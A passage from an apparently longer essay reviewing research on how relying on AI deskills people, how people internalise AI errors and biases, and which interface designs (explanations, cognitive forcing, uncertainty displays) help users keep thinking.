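Doctors get much of their practice from routine work. Suppose ten junior doctors share 1,000 patients with chest pain each year, of whom 900 have straightforward problems. If software handles those 900, each junior doctor sees ten patients a year instead of 100, and all ten are difficult. The doctors also have less chance to learn what an ordinary case looks like, which would help them recognise an unusual one.

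Junior doctors can lose practice at making clinical decisions even if they still see patients. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a trainee planning treatment for a complicated fracture. Traditionally, the trainee studies the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If AI supplies the fracture's classification and the plan at once, the trainee may become good at checking answers without learning how to produce them.

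Senior staff may also have less reason to involve juniors. Matt Beane, who studied the arrival of robotic surgery, argues in a talk reported by MIT Sloan that automation lets one expert do work that used to require a novice's help. Novices are slower and make mistakes, so once they are optional, the practical time to bring them in "is likely never". Something similar may be happening in software. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, the juniors described no longer asking senior colleagues how to write something, because AI now answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions and overall design.

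Ke and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026 that medical trainees who rely on AI in their early years may never develop the reasoning they need to practice safely on their own. They admitted that "direct evidence from medical training is absent" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026) and based their argument on learning theory and early results from outside medicine.

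Nan Liu, one of the paper's authors, told Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, that this could happen in three ways. Students may not learn to reason because AI supplies the answers. They may also not learn when to trust AI and when to check it, or how to monitor their own thinking and recognise when they are unsure. The students in Turkey who overestimated what they had learned are a small example of the third problem.

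Some evidence suggests that AI can help trainees acquire skills. Cottingham mentions a study in which trainee radiologists made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. AI can also show students far more cases than any one hospital can and give them immediate feedback.

A more fundamental objection is that diagnosis, like open surgery, may become a skill that doctors need less often. Tanner reports on a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, a now outdated OpenAI model, matched or outperformed doctors at diagnosis. If AI is right more often than a trainee will ever be, patients may gain little if she learns to diagnose alone. But hospitals still expect doctors to catch AI's mistakes, and in the mammography experiment the experienced radiologists were better at that. Hospitals therefore have a reason to train doctors to reason without AI, at least until something else checks its work more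 reliably.

A hospital that gives routine cases to AI saves time immediately, but the gaps in its junior doctors' skills appear years later, when those doctors may be working at another hospital. Medical schools and licensing bodies are therefore better placed than a single employer to insist on unaided practice.

Nan Liu and his co-authors propose introducing students to AI in stages. Students would first have to show that they can reason independently, then practise finding and correcting AI's errors, and only later use AI with patients under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests withholding AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. Nobody has yet shown that this order produces better doctors, and it would deny beginners help that might benefit their patients. The argument for it is that students who can't yet reason alone are unlikely to recognise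 a mistake that AI states confidently, and may learn it as a fact.

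## Taking over a machine's assumptions

A student who learns an AI's mistake as a fact has picked up something from the machine, which is different from losing an ability or never gaining one. This can also happen to people who are good at their jobs. Suppose the bakery's payroll program rounds overtime down to the nearest quarter hour because a programmer once decided it should. One week the program stops working and Priya does the payroll on paper. She pays a baker who stayed 25 minutes late for 15. When he asks why, she tells him this is how overtime works.

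An internalised assumption is a rule, error or standard that a person took from a machine, applies without it and no longer recognises as the machine's. There are three tests for one:

1. Origin: did the assumption come from the machine?
2. Absence: does it guide the person's judgement when the machine is not there?
3. Ownership: does the person now take it for their own view, or for plain fact?

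Each test rules out a case that only resembles taking over a machine's assumption. If Priya already rounded overtime down in her last job, she didn't get the rule from the program. If she accepts the program's figures but counts the full 25 minutes when she works on paper, she follows the rule only while using the program. If she says she rounded down to match the program, she knows the rule is the program's and can drop it when the baker objects.

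An assumption that someone takes over from a machine can be correct. If the bakers' contracts did require rounding down, Priya would have learned something true from the program. Researchers mostly study errors because errors are easier to trace. When people who used a faulty machine make the same odd mistake as the machine, and other people don't, the machine is probably the source.

### An error that outlasted the advice

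Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, built a task around such a mistake. Participants pretended to diagnose an invented illness from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells. Either colour could be the majority, with a split of 80/20, 70/30 or 60/40. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive. The other half had the opposite rule. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few people who could not apply the rule.

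In the second of three experiments, 199 people then classified 60 samples, ten of each ratio. Half worked alone, while the other half saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten 40/60 samples. Then the labels disappeared, and everyone classified another 25 samples alone, including five 40/60 ones.

While the AI's labels were shown, people who saw them misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the labels were removed, the figures were 18% and 5%. Both groups classified at least 97% of the other samples correctly in both phases, so the people who had used the AI were repeating its particular mistake rather than being careless in general. The researchers had assigned people to the AI at random, so the mistake clearly passes the test of origin.

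In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and were told on screen when the AI was off. Those who had the AI first misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples with it and 33% afterwards without it, a drop that could be due to chance. Those who started without the AI misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples before they used it.

The unaided phase also included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had used the AI put an average of 3.72 of these five samples into the category that the AI had wrongly assigned to the 40/60 samples. People who had not yet used it put 2.65 there, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (2.91 against 2.15).

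Vicente and Matute consider whether people who had relied on the labels needed time to start looking carefully again, or had learned a new way of classifying samples. Learning seems the better explanation. Inattentive people should also have misclassified the 60/40 samples, which are just as close to an even split, but participants got 98% or 99% of those right just after the AI was removed. The AI's labels also fit a simple rule. For participants whose instructions linked dark cells to the illness, the AI labelled a sample positive whenever at least 40% of its cells were dark. Someone who learned that rule would call the 50/50 samples positive, misclassify the 40/60 samples and get the rest right.

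Participants had some reason to take over the machine's assumption. The researchers mention feedback only for the practice round, so afterwards the label was the only hint about the right answer. A participant who kept disagreeing with the label on close calls could reasonably wonder whether she was misjudging the colours.

People also kept making the error without the AI, at least for the few minutes that the unaided phase lasted. It is less clear whether they thought the rule behind it was their own. In the second experiment 58% of the people with the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third about 81% of participants did. But nobody asked them why they had classified a 40/60 sample as they did. Someone can know that the AI made mistakes without realising that her own idea of a borderline sample came from it. Or she may have decided that the AI was better at close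 calls and followed its example on purpose.

Participants also varied widely. In the third experiment, the standard deviation of the unaided error rate (38 percentage points) was larger than the average (33%), so some participants probably repeated the AI's error almost every time, while many others rarely did.

### How much a warning helps

If people take over an AI's errors because they trust it, a warning might protect them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with the same task. In the first, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

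The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong, when they were working without it.

| Experiment | No AI beforehand | AI with a warning | AI without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 5% | – | 18% |
| 2023, third | 7% | – | 33% |
| 2026, first | – | 7% | 19% |
| 2026, second | – | about 14% | about 28% |
| 2026, third | 6% | 15% | 24% |

In the first 2026 experiment, the warned group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. Students who read that 80% were correct misclassified 13%.

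Warned participants repeated the error between a third and two-thirds less often in all three experiments, but the individual results are weaker than this pattern suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was gone. In the second, warned participants made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. In the third, they did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning worked. But they did not differ significantly from unwarned participants either, and their error rate of 15% was exactly halfway between the rates of the other two groups.

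A general warning therefore probably helps, but it doesn't remove the effect. In the first two experiments, it also made no detectable difference to how people classified the ambiguous 50/50 samples. One likely reason is that it told people the AI could be wrong without telling them which answers were wrong. Knowing how often a machine is wrong is little help without that information. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet these students repeated the AI's error most often.

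### Doctors who could see the results

People at work often learn how their decisions turned out, which might correct a false assumption. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 practising doctors this kind of feedback. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

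The classification was meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. The doctors rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The doctors' own decisions helped to make the AI's labels look right. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the true recovery rates, a typical doctor would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the other 30. The gap arose because she had treated more people in the first group. Comparing only the patients who got the drug would have shown the same recovery rate in both groups. A typical doctor also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had little chance to learn how they would have done without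 the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not realise it.

The belief came from the labels, because the patients did not differ in any other way. But the labels stayed on the screen throughout, and the final questions referred to them, so the experiment did not test what doctors would believe without them. It does suggest how a machine's assumption could come to seem like the person's own, since a doctor in this position could sincerely say she had watched the drug work better in some patients than in others.

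### From people to a machine and back

The researchers introduced the errors in these experiments, but real AI systems often pick up errors from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI and back to people.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and the program answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

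The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. Suppose people answered at random, but chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A program that does the same will match their answers on about 50% of sets (0.53² + 0.47²). A program that always answers "more sad" will match them on 53%, so training favours it. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it answered "more sad" for every set. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

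Next, new participants judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The important measure was their first answer to each set. Other groups saw answers from people instead, and in two of the four groups the researchers lied about the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants heard | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed answer after a disagreement |
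|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | | 11% |

People became more biased with an AI than with another person, for two reasons. The AI's answers were more biased and more consistent, which made the pattern easier to learn. People also gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI, and they changed their own answers about as often when the "AI" was really a person as when it was an AI. The AI's answers alone, or the AI label alone, produced about half the increase in bias that the two produced together.

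Participants answered before the AI did, so they weren't copying its answer. But they may have been anticipating it, because the AI remained their partner until the end. The experiment therefore only partly tests whether people keep a machine's assumptions once it is gone. Vicente and Matute provide better evidence on this question, because their participants also worked through a phase without the AI's help.

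Glickman and Sharot come closer than anyone to testing ownership. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving right on a screen. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that gave answers about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. By the researchers' measures, these two algorithms had equal influence, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more.

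People therefore underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, which is different from being unaware of its influence. The influence was also modest, with participants taking on about 2 of the algorithm's 25 points of error, and about 5 in a follow-up with more exposure to the biased algorithm alone.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men, although only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the AI's pictures and 38% afterward. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure was 28% before and 27% after. Judging who is likely to be a financial manager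 is closer to an everyday belief than counting dots is. But participants knew that the pictures were of financial managers and came from an AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

### Standards that people attribute to an AI

People can also adapt to a standard the machine may not have. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies, with 13,342 participants in total, on how people present themselves when they expect an AI to judge them. The researchers found that people stress their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion, a pattern they call the AI assessment effect.

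In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach to a task as more analytical than did those who expected a person (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). In another study, with real consequences, nearly 1,800 people ranked eight of their own qualities to get into a paid research pool. They put the analytical ones higher when they expected an algorithm to judge them. The pattern also appeared among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job, though the researchers could not assign them to the two versions of the advertisement entirely at random.

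These people may have adopted the AI's standard or only described themselves to suit it. The clearest evidence comes from a study in which 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Those who switched between an AI and a human assessor rated themselves 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, which suggests they were strategically adjusting their answers to the assessor. If they had internalised the standard, those who started with the AI should have kept describing themselves the same way to a person.

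Two further studies changed what people believed about the AI. When participants had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they had to explain why it might value emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor did. Applicants who change their self-presentation this easily still regard the standard as the assessor's. The standard also fails the test of origin, because the AI had given them no information about its criteria and they relied on their own idea of AI.

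Strategic behaviour can still matter to an employer. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if a job required a score of at least 6, then 27% of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. Applicants may also be wrong about what an AI assesses, since it can be set up to look for warmth or imagination.

Similar guesses may affect the work itself. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a bonus for the best 30%. All the participants knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). Their captions were worse than the other group's captions of the same length, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations,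 though this doesn't mean they were worse overall.

Participants may have assumed that an AI rewards length or is easy to fool. The experiment did not then ask them to write for themselves or for a human reader, so there is no evidence that their idea of a good caption had changed, though it might after years of such work. Employers have a strong reason to use AI graders. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day's programming to grade every caption with AI, and $6,480 on three graduate students, who took an average of 54 hours each.

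### Goals that change to fit the tool

People can also take over a goal. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people often adjust their ends to suit the means they have, instead of choosing means to suit their ends. He called this reverse adaptation. For example, an organisation that has finished the job it built its technology for may look for a new job that the technology can do.

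Suppose a city installs cameras that read number plates so that the police can find stolen cars. Car theft falls, and officials start using the cameras to fine people who drive in bus lanes. Ten years later, the city's road-safety plan covers every offence a camera can detect but leaves out passing too close to cyclists, which it cannot. If officials sincerely believe that the offences in the plan matter most, and would keep those priorities without the cameras, they have internalised an assumption that began as a limit of the equipment.

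However, a new tool can give people good reasons to want new things. It was reasonable for the Microsoft developer to take on some tedious updates once AI made them less work, and the city may be right to care about bus lanes. Reverse adaptation is a problem only if the new goal replaces one that people would still choose if they thought about it, which is hard to establish. Winner was also mainly describing large organisations, where priorities can change without any individual changing their mind.

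The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more personal process in *Value Capture* (2024). A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then an institution or a device offers a simple version, often a number, which takes over the person's decisions. Fitness trackers are one of his examples. A woman might buy a step counter because she wants to be healthier, which for her means sleeping well, swimming on Sundays and climbing the stairs without getting out of breath. Six months later, she might have given up swimming because it doesn't add to her step count, and be walking round the kitchen at 11 p.m. to get to 10,000.

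Nguyen objects that institutions design such measures to work for everybody and to allow comparisons, so the measures leave out whatever is particular to one person's life. Someone who adopts the measure as a goal stops working out for herself what health should mean in her life.

Under value capture, she can know that the watch set the target and still let it determine how she spends her evenings. If she goes back to swimming when the watch breaks, the tests would show that the number influenced her only while she could see it. But if she still thinks a day of swimming was lazy because she hardly walked, she has internalised the standard.

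The strongest reply to Nguyen is that a crude number can serve a rich value better than good intentions. A person who vaguely wants to be healthier can fool herself for years, but she cannot easily explain away a count of 2,000 steps. Nguyen accepts that measures are useful, and he has written in praise of games, in which players adopt a narrow goal, such as getting a ball into a net, and drop it when the game ends. The disagreement is over how often people fail to drop the goal. Neither he nor Winner offers experiments that would settle this. The Fields medallists make a similar argument about a whole profession when they complain about the use of famous problems as a benchmark.

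### Forecasters who did not follow the models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found no sign that forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, had taken on AI's errors. If people easily take on these errors, the effect should show up wherever large numbers of people make judgements that can later be checked, as they do on Metaculus.

He first gave 568 questions with known answers to three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models tended to make the same errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Consulting all three models therefore provides little more independent information than consulting one. Because the models shared errors, forecasters' own errors should also have shifted in a recognisable direction if they had copied any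 of them.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecasts from before and after. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But the models were often right, so forecasters who were simply learning more about the events would have moved the same way. To separate the two, he estimated

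*change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model's forecast − earlier forecast).*

Here *b* measures movement towards the truth and *c* measures extra movement towards the models. The estimate for *c* was 0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, if the models put an event's probability 20 percentage points higher than the crowd had, the crowd would have moved about half a point further towards them. The interval runs from about half a point away from the models to about one and a half points towards them.

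The study did not detect an effect, but it could easily have missed a real one. Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25 and lower is better, the crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161.

The timing also limits Spiro's result. The "after" forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months, and the models he compared it with came later. The result is good evidence that language models did not immediately influence skilled forecasters, but we can infer little from it about people who have now consulted much better models every day for years.

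Spiro's other finding has wider implications for the test of origin. He compared how far people and models overestimated the chances of events in five subject areas. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT came out, people's forecasts were too high by an average of 25.0 percentage points, and the models' by 24.9. The pattern across the five areas was also similar (a correlation of 0.87), although five areas are too few to be sure. The resemblance seemed to weaken after ChatGPT came out, but that could be due to chance.

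The models probably learned this optimism from what people had written, since people held it before the models existed. So when a person and a chatbot share an assumption, that alone doesn't show that the person got it from the chatbot. To show that, researchers need a record from before the person used the chatbot or a comparison group that never did. Even if the chatbot learned the error from people, it may still do harm by confirming what they already think.

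### What a fifteen-minute task can't show

Vicente and Matute's data don't establish their 2023 claim that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term". The 2026 versions of the task took people 13 or 14 minutes on average, and the unaided phase came straight after the phase with the AI. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the effect they found lasts.

The ownership test is particularly hard to meet in such a short time. Someone who read an AI's label two minutes ago can usually remember it. She probably has to forget where she learned the AI's rule before she can mistake it for common knowledge, as Priya had forgotten about the payroll program, and forgetting may take months. Short experiments could therefore underestimate how often people internalise assumptions.

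They could also overestimate it, because participants had no previous beliefs about an invented illness and nothing to lose by being wrong. A pathologist who adopted an AI's error would have textbooks, colleagues and later test results to contradict it. But contrary evidence doesn't always help, since the doctors in the experiment with the useless labels misread the results in front of them.

An answer in a short task may not express a belief. A participant who has spent ten minutes calling borderline samples positive may carry on out of habit, and stop as soon as someone asks her to count the cells. Researchers could find out by inviting participants back after a month, paying them for correct answers and asking them to explain each one, but none of these experiments did this. Participants who still made the AI's error and defended it with reasons of their own would have met all three tests.

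SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes one clinician, Rickard, who worked with an AI model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The Toronto children's hospital was running the model silently, meaning that its predictions about real patients did not inform their care. Rickard found that she had begun to predict the model's results. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The research team called this induced belief revision.

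The change lasted far longer than any laboratory effect, and it may have spared children an unpleasant procedure. It is less clear whether the model's predictions caused it. *The silent trial*, a paper on what appears to be the same model, reports that the researchers hid the predictions from the clinical team. SickKids links such intuitions to collecting and labelling data, so Rickard may have learned which features matter by preparing the scans for the model. Three more years of experience could also have made her more selective. In any case, she no longer meets the test of ownership. Now that her colleagues have suggested where her intuition came from, she can check it against what happened to the children she did not send for a scan.

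## Interfaces and assistants that keep users thinking

Rickard could question her intuition only in hindsight, but software can help people question a machine's answer while they are still working. For example, it can show evidence to compare with the answer, or withhold the answer until they have reached their own. All such methods require some time or effort from the user, and researchers have tried to measure the benefits.

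### Displays that show what must be true

Around 1990, the engineer Kim Vicente and the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design. An ecological interface shows the readings found on an ordinary control screen and also the constraints of the work, which are the relations that must hold between those readings if everything is in order.

Vicente and Rasmussen's example was a simulated plant in which an operator keeps two tanks of water at the right level and temperature. For each tank,

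*change in volume = inflow − outflow.*

If 10 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume must rise by 2 litres a second. The ecological screen draws the inflow above the tank and the outflow below it, and joins them with a line whose slope shows which way the level should be moving. If the line slopes towards "rising" but the level stays still, the operator can see that water is leaking or that a reading is wrong, even if nobody foresaw that fault and wrote an alarm for it.

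In experiments with this plant, people generally diagnosed faults better with the ecological display than with a conventional one. But in a small six-month study that Vicente co-wrote, the display gave people deeper knowledge of the plant only if they thought about what it showed them. People could also learn to keep the lines straight without asking why. The display also makes the operator's screen busier, and the designer has to work out the constraints in advance.

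Simkute and colleagues list ecological interface design among the remedies for the problems of generative AI. It should suit some generative AI tasks better than others. An accountant's receipts have to match the payments on the client's bank statement, so her software could show the two totals side by side and highlight any difference. A chart that plotted both receivers' positions could have helped the officers of the Royal Majesty, because two different positions for the same ship would mean that at least one was wrong. The requirements for a good letter to a landlord are much harder to show visually.

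### Why explanations often fail

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23). Explanations from the AI, which might be expected to help people spot bad reasoning, made no significant difference, and neither did displaying its confidence.

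These results measure performance, which can hide changes in over-reliance. In one of the experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. An explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the AI blindly would have raised that last score to 73%. To find out whether explanations help people think, researchers have to look at cases where the AI is wrong.

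The same problem affects a newer, more favourable result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. This time, people gained more from using AI over working alone when it gave explanations. But they also gained more when the AI was better than they were, so explanations may have just led them to accept more of its answers, right or wrong. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

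Explanations fail partly because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and partly because checking the explanation can take as much work as doing the task. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, a person checking the total has to estimate every ingredient.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this second reason in five studies with 731 people solving mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also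 relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money, which suggests that they were weighing whether to check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them verify the answer. Most explanations describe which features influenced the AI, such as the words that made a review look fake, but knowing those words doesn't tell someone whether the review is fake. A path drawn through a maze can be verified, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but the AI's answer may still be right, since the maze may have another route out.

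Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. In all five tests where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation worked as well. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation lets people verify an answer is partly a matter of judgement.

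Faster checks are also worthwhile at lower error rates. In the earlier example, a 5-minute check was worthwhile only if the machine was wrong more than 3.1% of the time. If a link to the exact line of a receipt cuts the check to 30 seconds, the threshold drops to about 0.3%. As machines get more accurate, people will have reason to keep checking only if checks get faster too. But while the tenant can click a link to see whether a housing rule exists, she can't use it to find out whether the chatbot missed a better argument.

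### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing takes the opposite approach, using interface features that require users to think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Most current work on it builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021).

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

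| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter. It did not make people more accurate overall, so they must also have rejected more of the AI's good suggestions. Judging by the figures, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, people who worked without its help still did far better than everyone else.

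On a second, harder measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, forcing made no significant difference to over-reliance (26% compared with 30%).

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They did not find the task more difficult, and the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. However, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

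On the harder measure, forcing helped only people who said they enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, they went from 2% correct to 11%. On the easier measure, forcing helped them and everyone else by similar amounts. Designers therefore can't assume that forcing will protect the people most inclined to accept any answer.

### When answering first helps

The study of meals set no deadline, but people at work often have one. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some biased or irrelevant, about a town with polluted land. Participants wrote an essay defending a decision on a company's proposal. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot with access to the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score mainly reflects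 how many valid arguments people made.

| Chatbot available | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than people who had to wait for it. With 30 minutes, those who had to wait scored higher, though none of the pairwise differences between the 30-minute scores was significant. The effect of when people got the chatbot did depend significantly on how much time they had.

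People who had 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people with no chatbot. Those who got the chatbot only at the end made about as many arguments as people who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. They may have used it to find objections to a view they had already formed.

A tenant with a free evening to write a letter might benefit from listing her own arguments before she opens a chatbot, but if she has to send the letter in ten minutes, doing so could make it worse. An interface that always makes people answer first ignores this difference, and it will annoy and harm users most when they are short of time.

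### Delays and questions

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six ways of making a chatbot less convenient. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another required people to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. A third let people read the reply only while holding down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0, and a fourth showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. The last two limited the reply to a single sentence or to only questions.

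Twenty-four people used these chatbots for short writing tasks. All six designs took longer than an ordinary chatbot, felt like more work, and made people feel that the text was more their own. That sense of ownership has some value to a writer, but it could come from any added difficulty in producing the text. The effects on memory were less consistent. Chen and Gero found that friction helped when the effort went into forming or interpreting an answer and got in the way when it went into satisfying the interface, for example by holding down four keys.

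The content of a question matters too. AI agents often present a plan before they start work, so the user can catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging them, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out what would happen if one step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

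People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered what-if questions missed the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people with no questions, so the study doesn't show that asking questions was better than asking none. When the researchers adjusted for participants' traits and the differences between tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of giving accurate feedback with the assumption questions were less than half the odds with no questions. The abstract's conclusion that these questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

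### Showing where the machine is unsure

An assistant could also point out which parts of its answer are doubtful, which a general warning about AI error does not do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that got four of them wrong. One version gave a single figure for the whole answer, another gave a figure for each step in the reasoning, and the third highlighted individual words.

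None of the three versions reliably made people more accurate. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. The overall figure and the figures for each step did not, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The figures for each step also made people less likely to search the web or follow the links provided, as if they treated the figures as a substitute for checking.

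Part of the trouble may lie in what the highlighting measures. The program calculated a word's uncertainty as

*1 − the probability the model gave to that word.*

The probability a language model gives a word doesn't measure whether the word is true. If "large" and "big" would both be correct, the model may split the probability between them and give each a fairly low one. It can also give a high probability to a false word. When an interface marks only the low-probability words, a reader who takes the unmarked ones as safe is therefore misled. Better measures may help, but a confidence figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers marked "90% sure" are right.

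Even when the marks are accurate, someone with a long answer and little time still has to decide which of the doubtful parts matter, as *U-Lens* (2026) points out. If a chatbot marks six uncertain statements in the tenant's letter, she needs to know that the one about the deadline matters more than the one about the landlord's middle name, because a wrong deadline could lose her the deposit.

### The manner of a chatbot

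A chatbot has few buttons, so much of its interface is the way it replies. It can give the whole answer or a hint, ask what the user has tried, or add that it has not looked up whether a rule is still in force. If true, a note like that is useful because it tells the user what to check.

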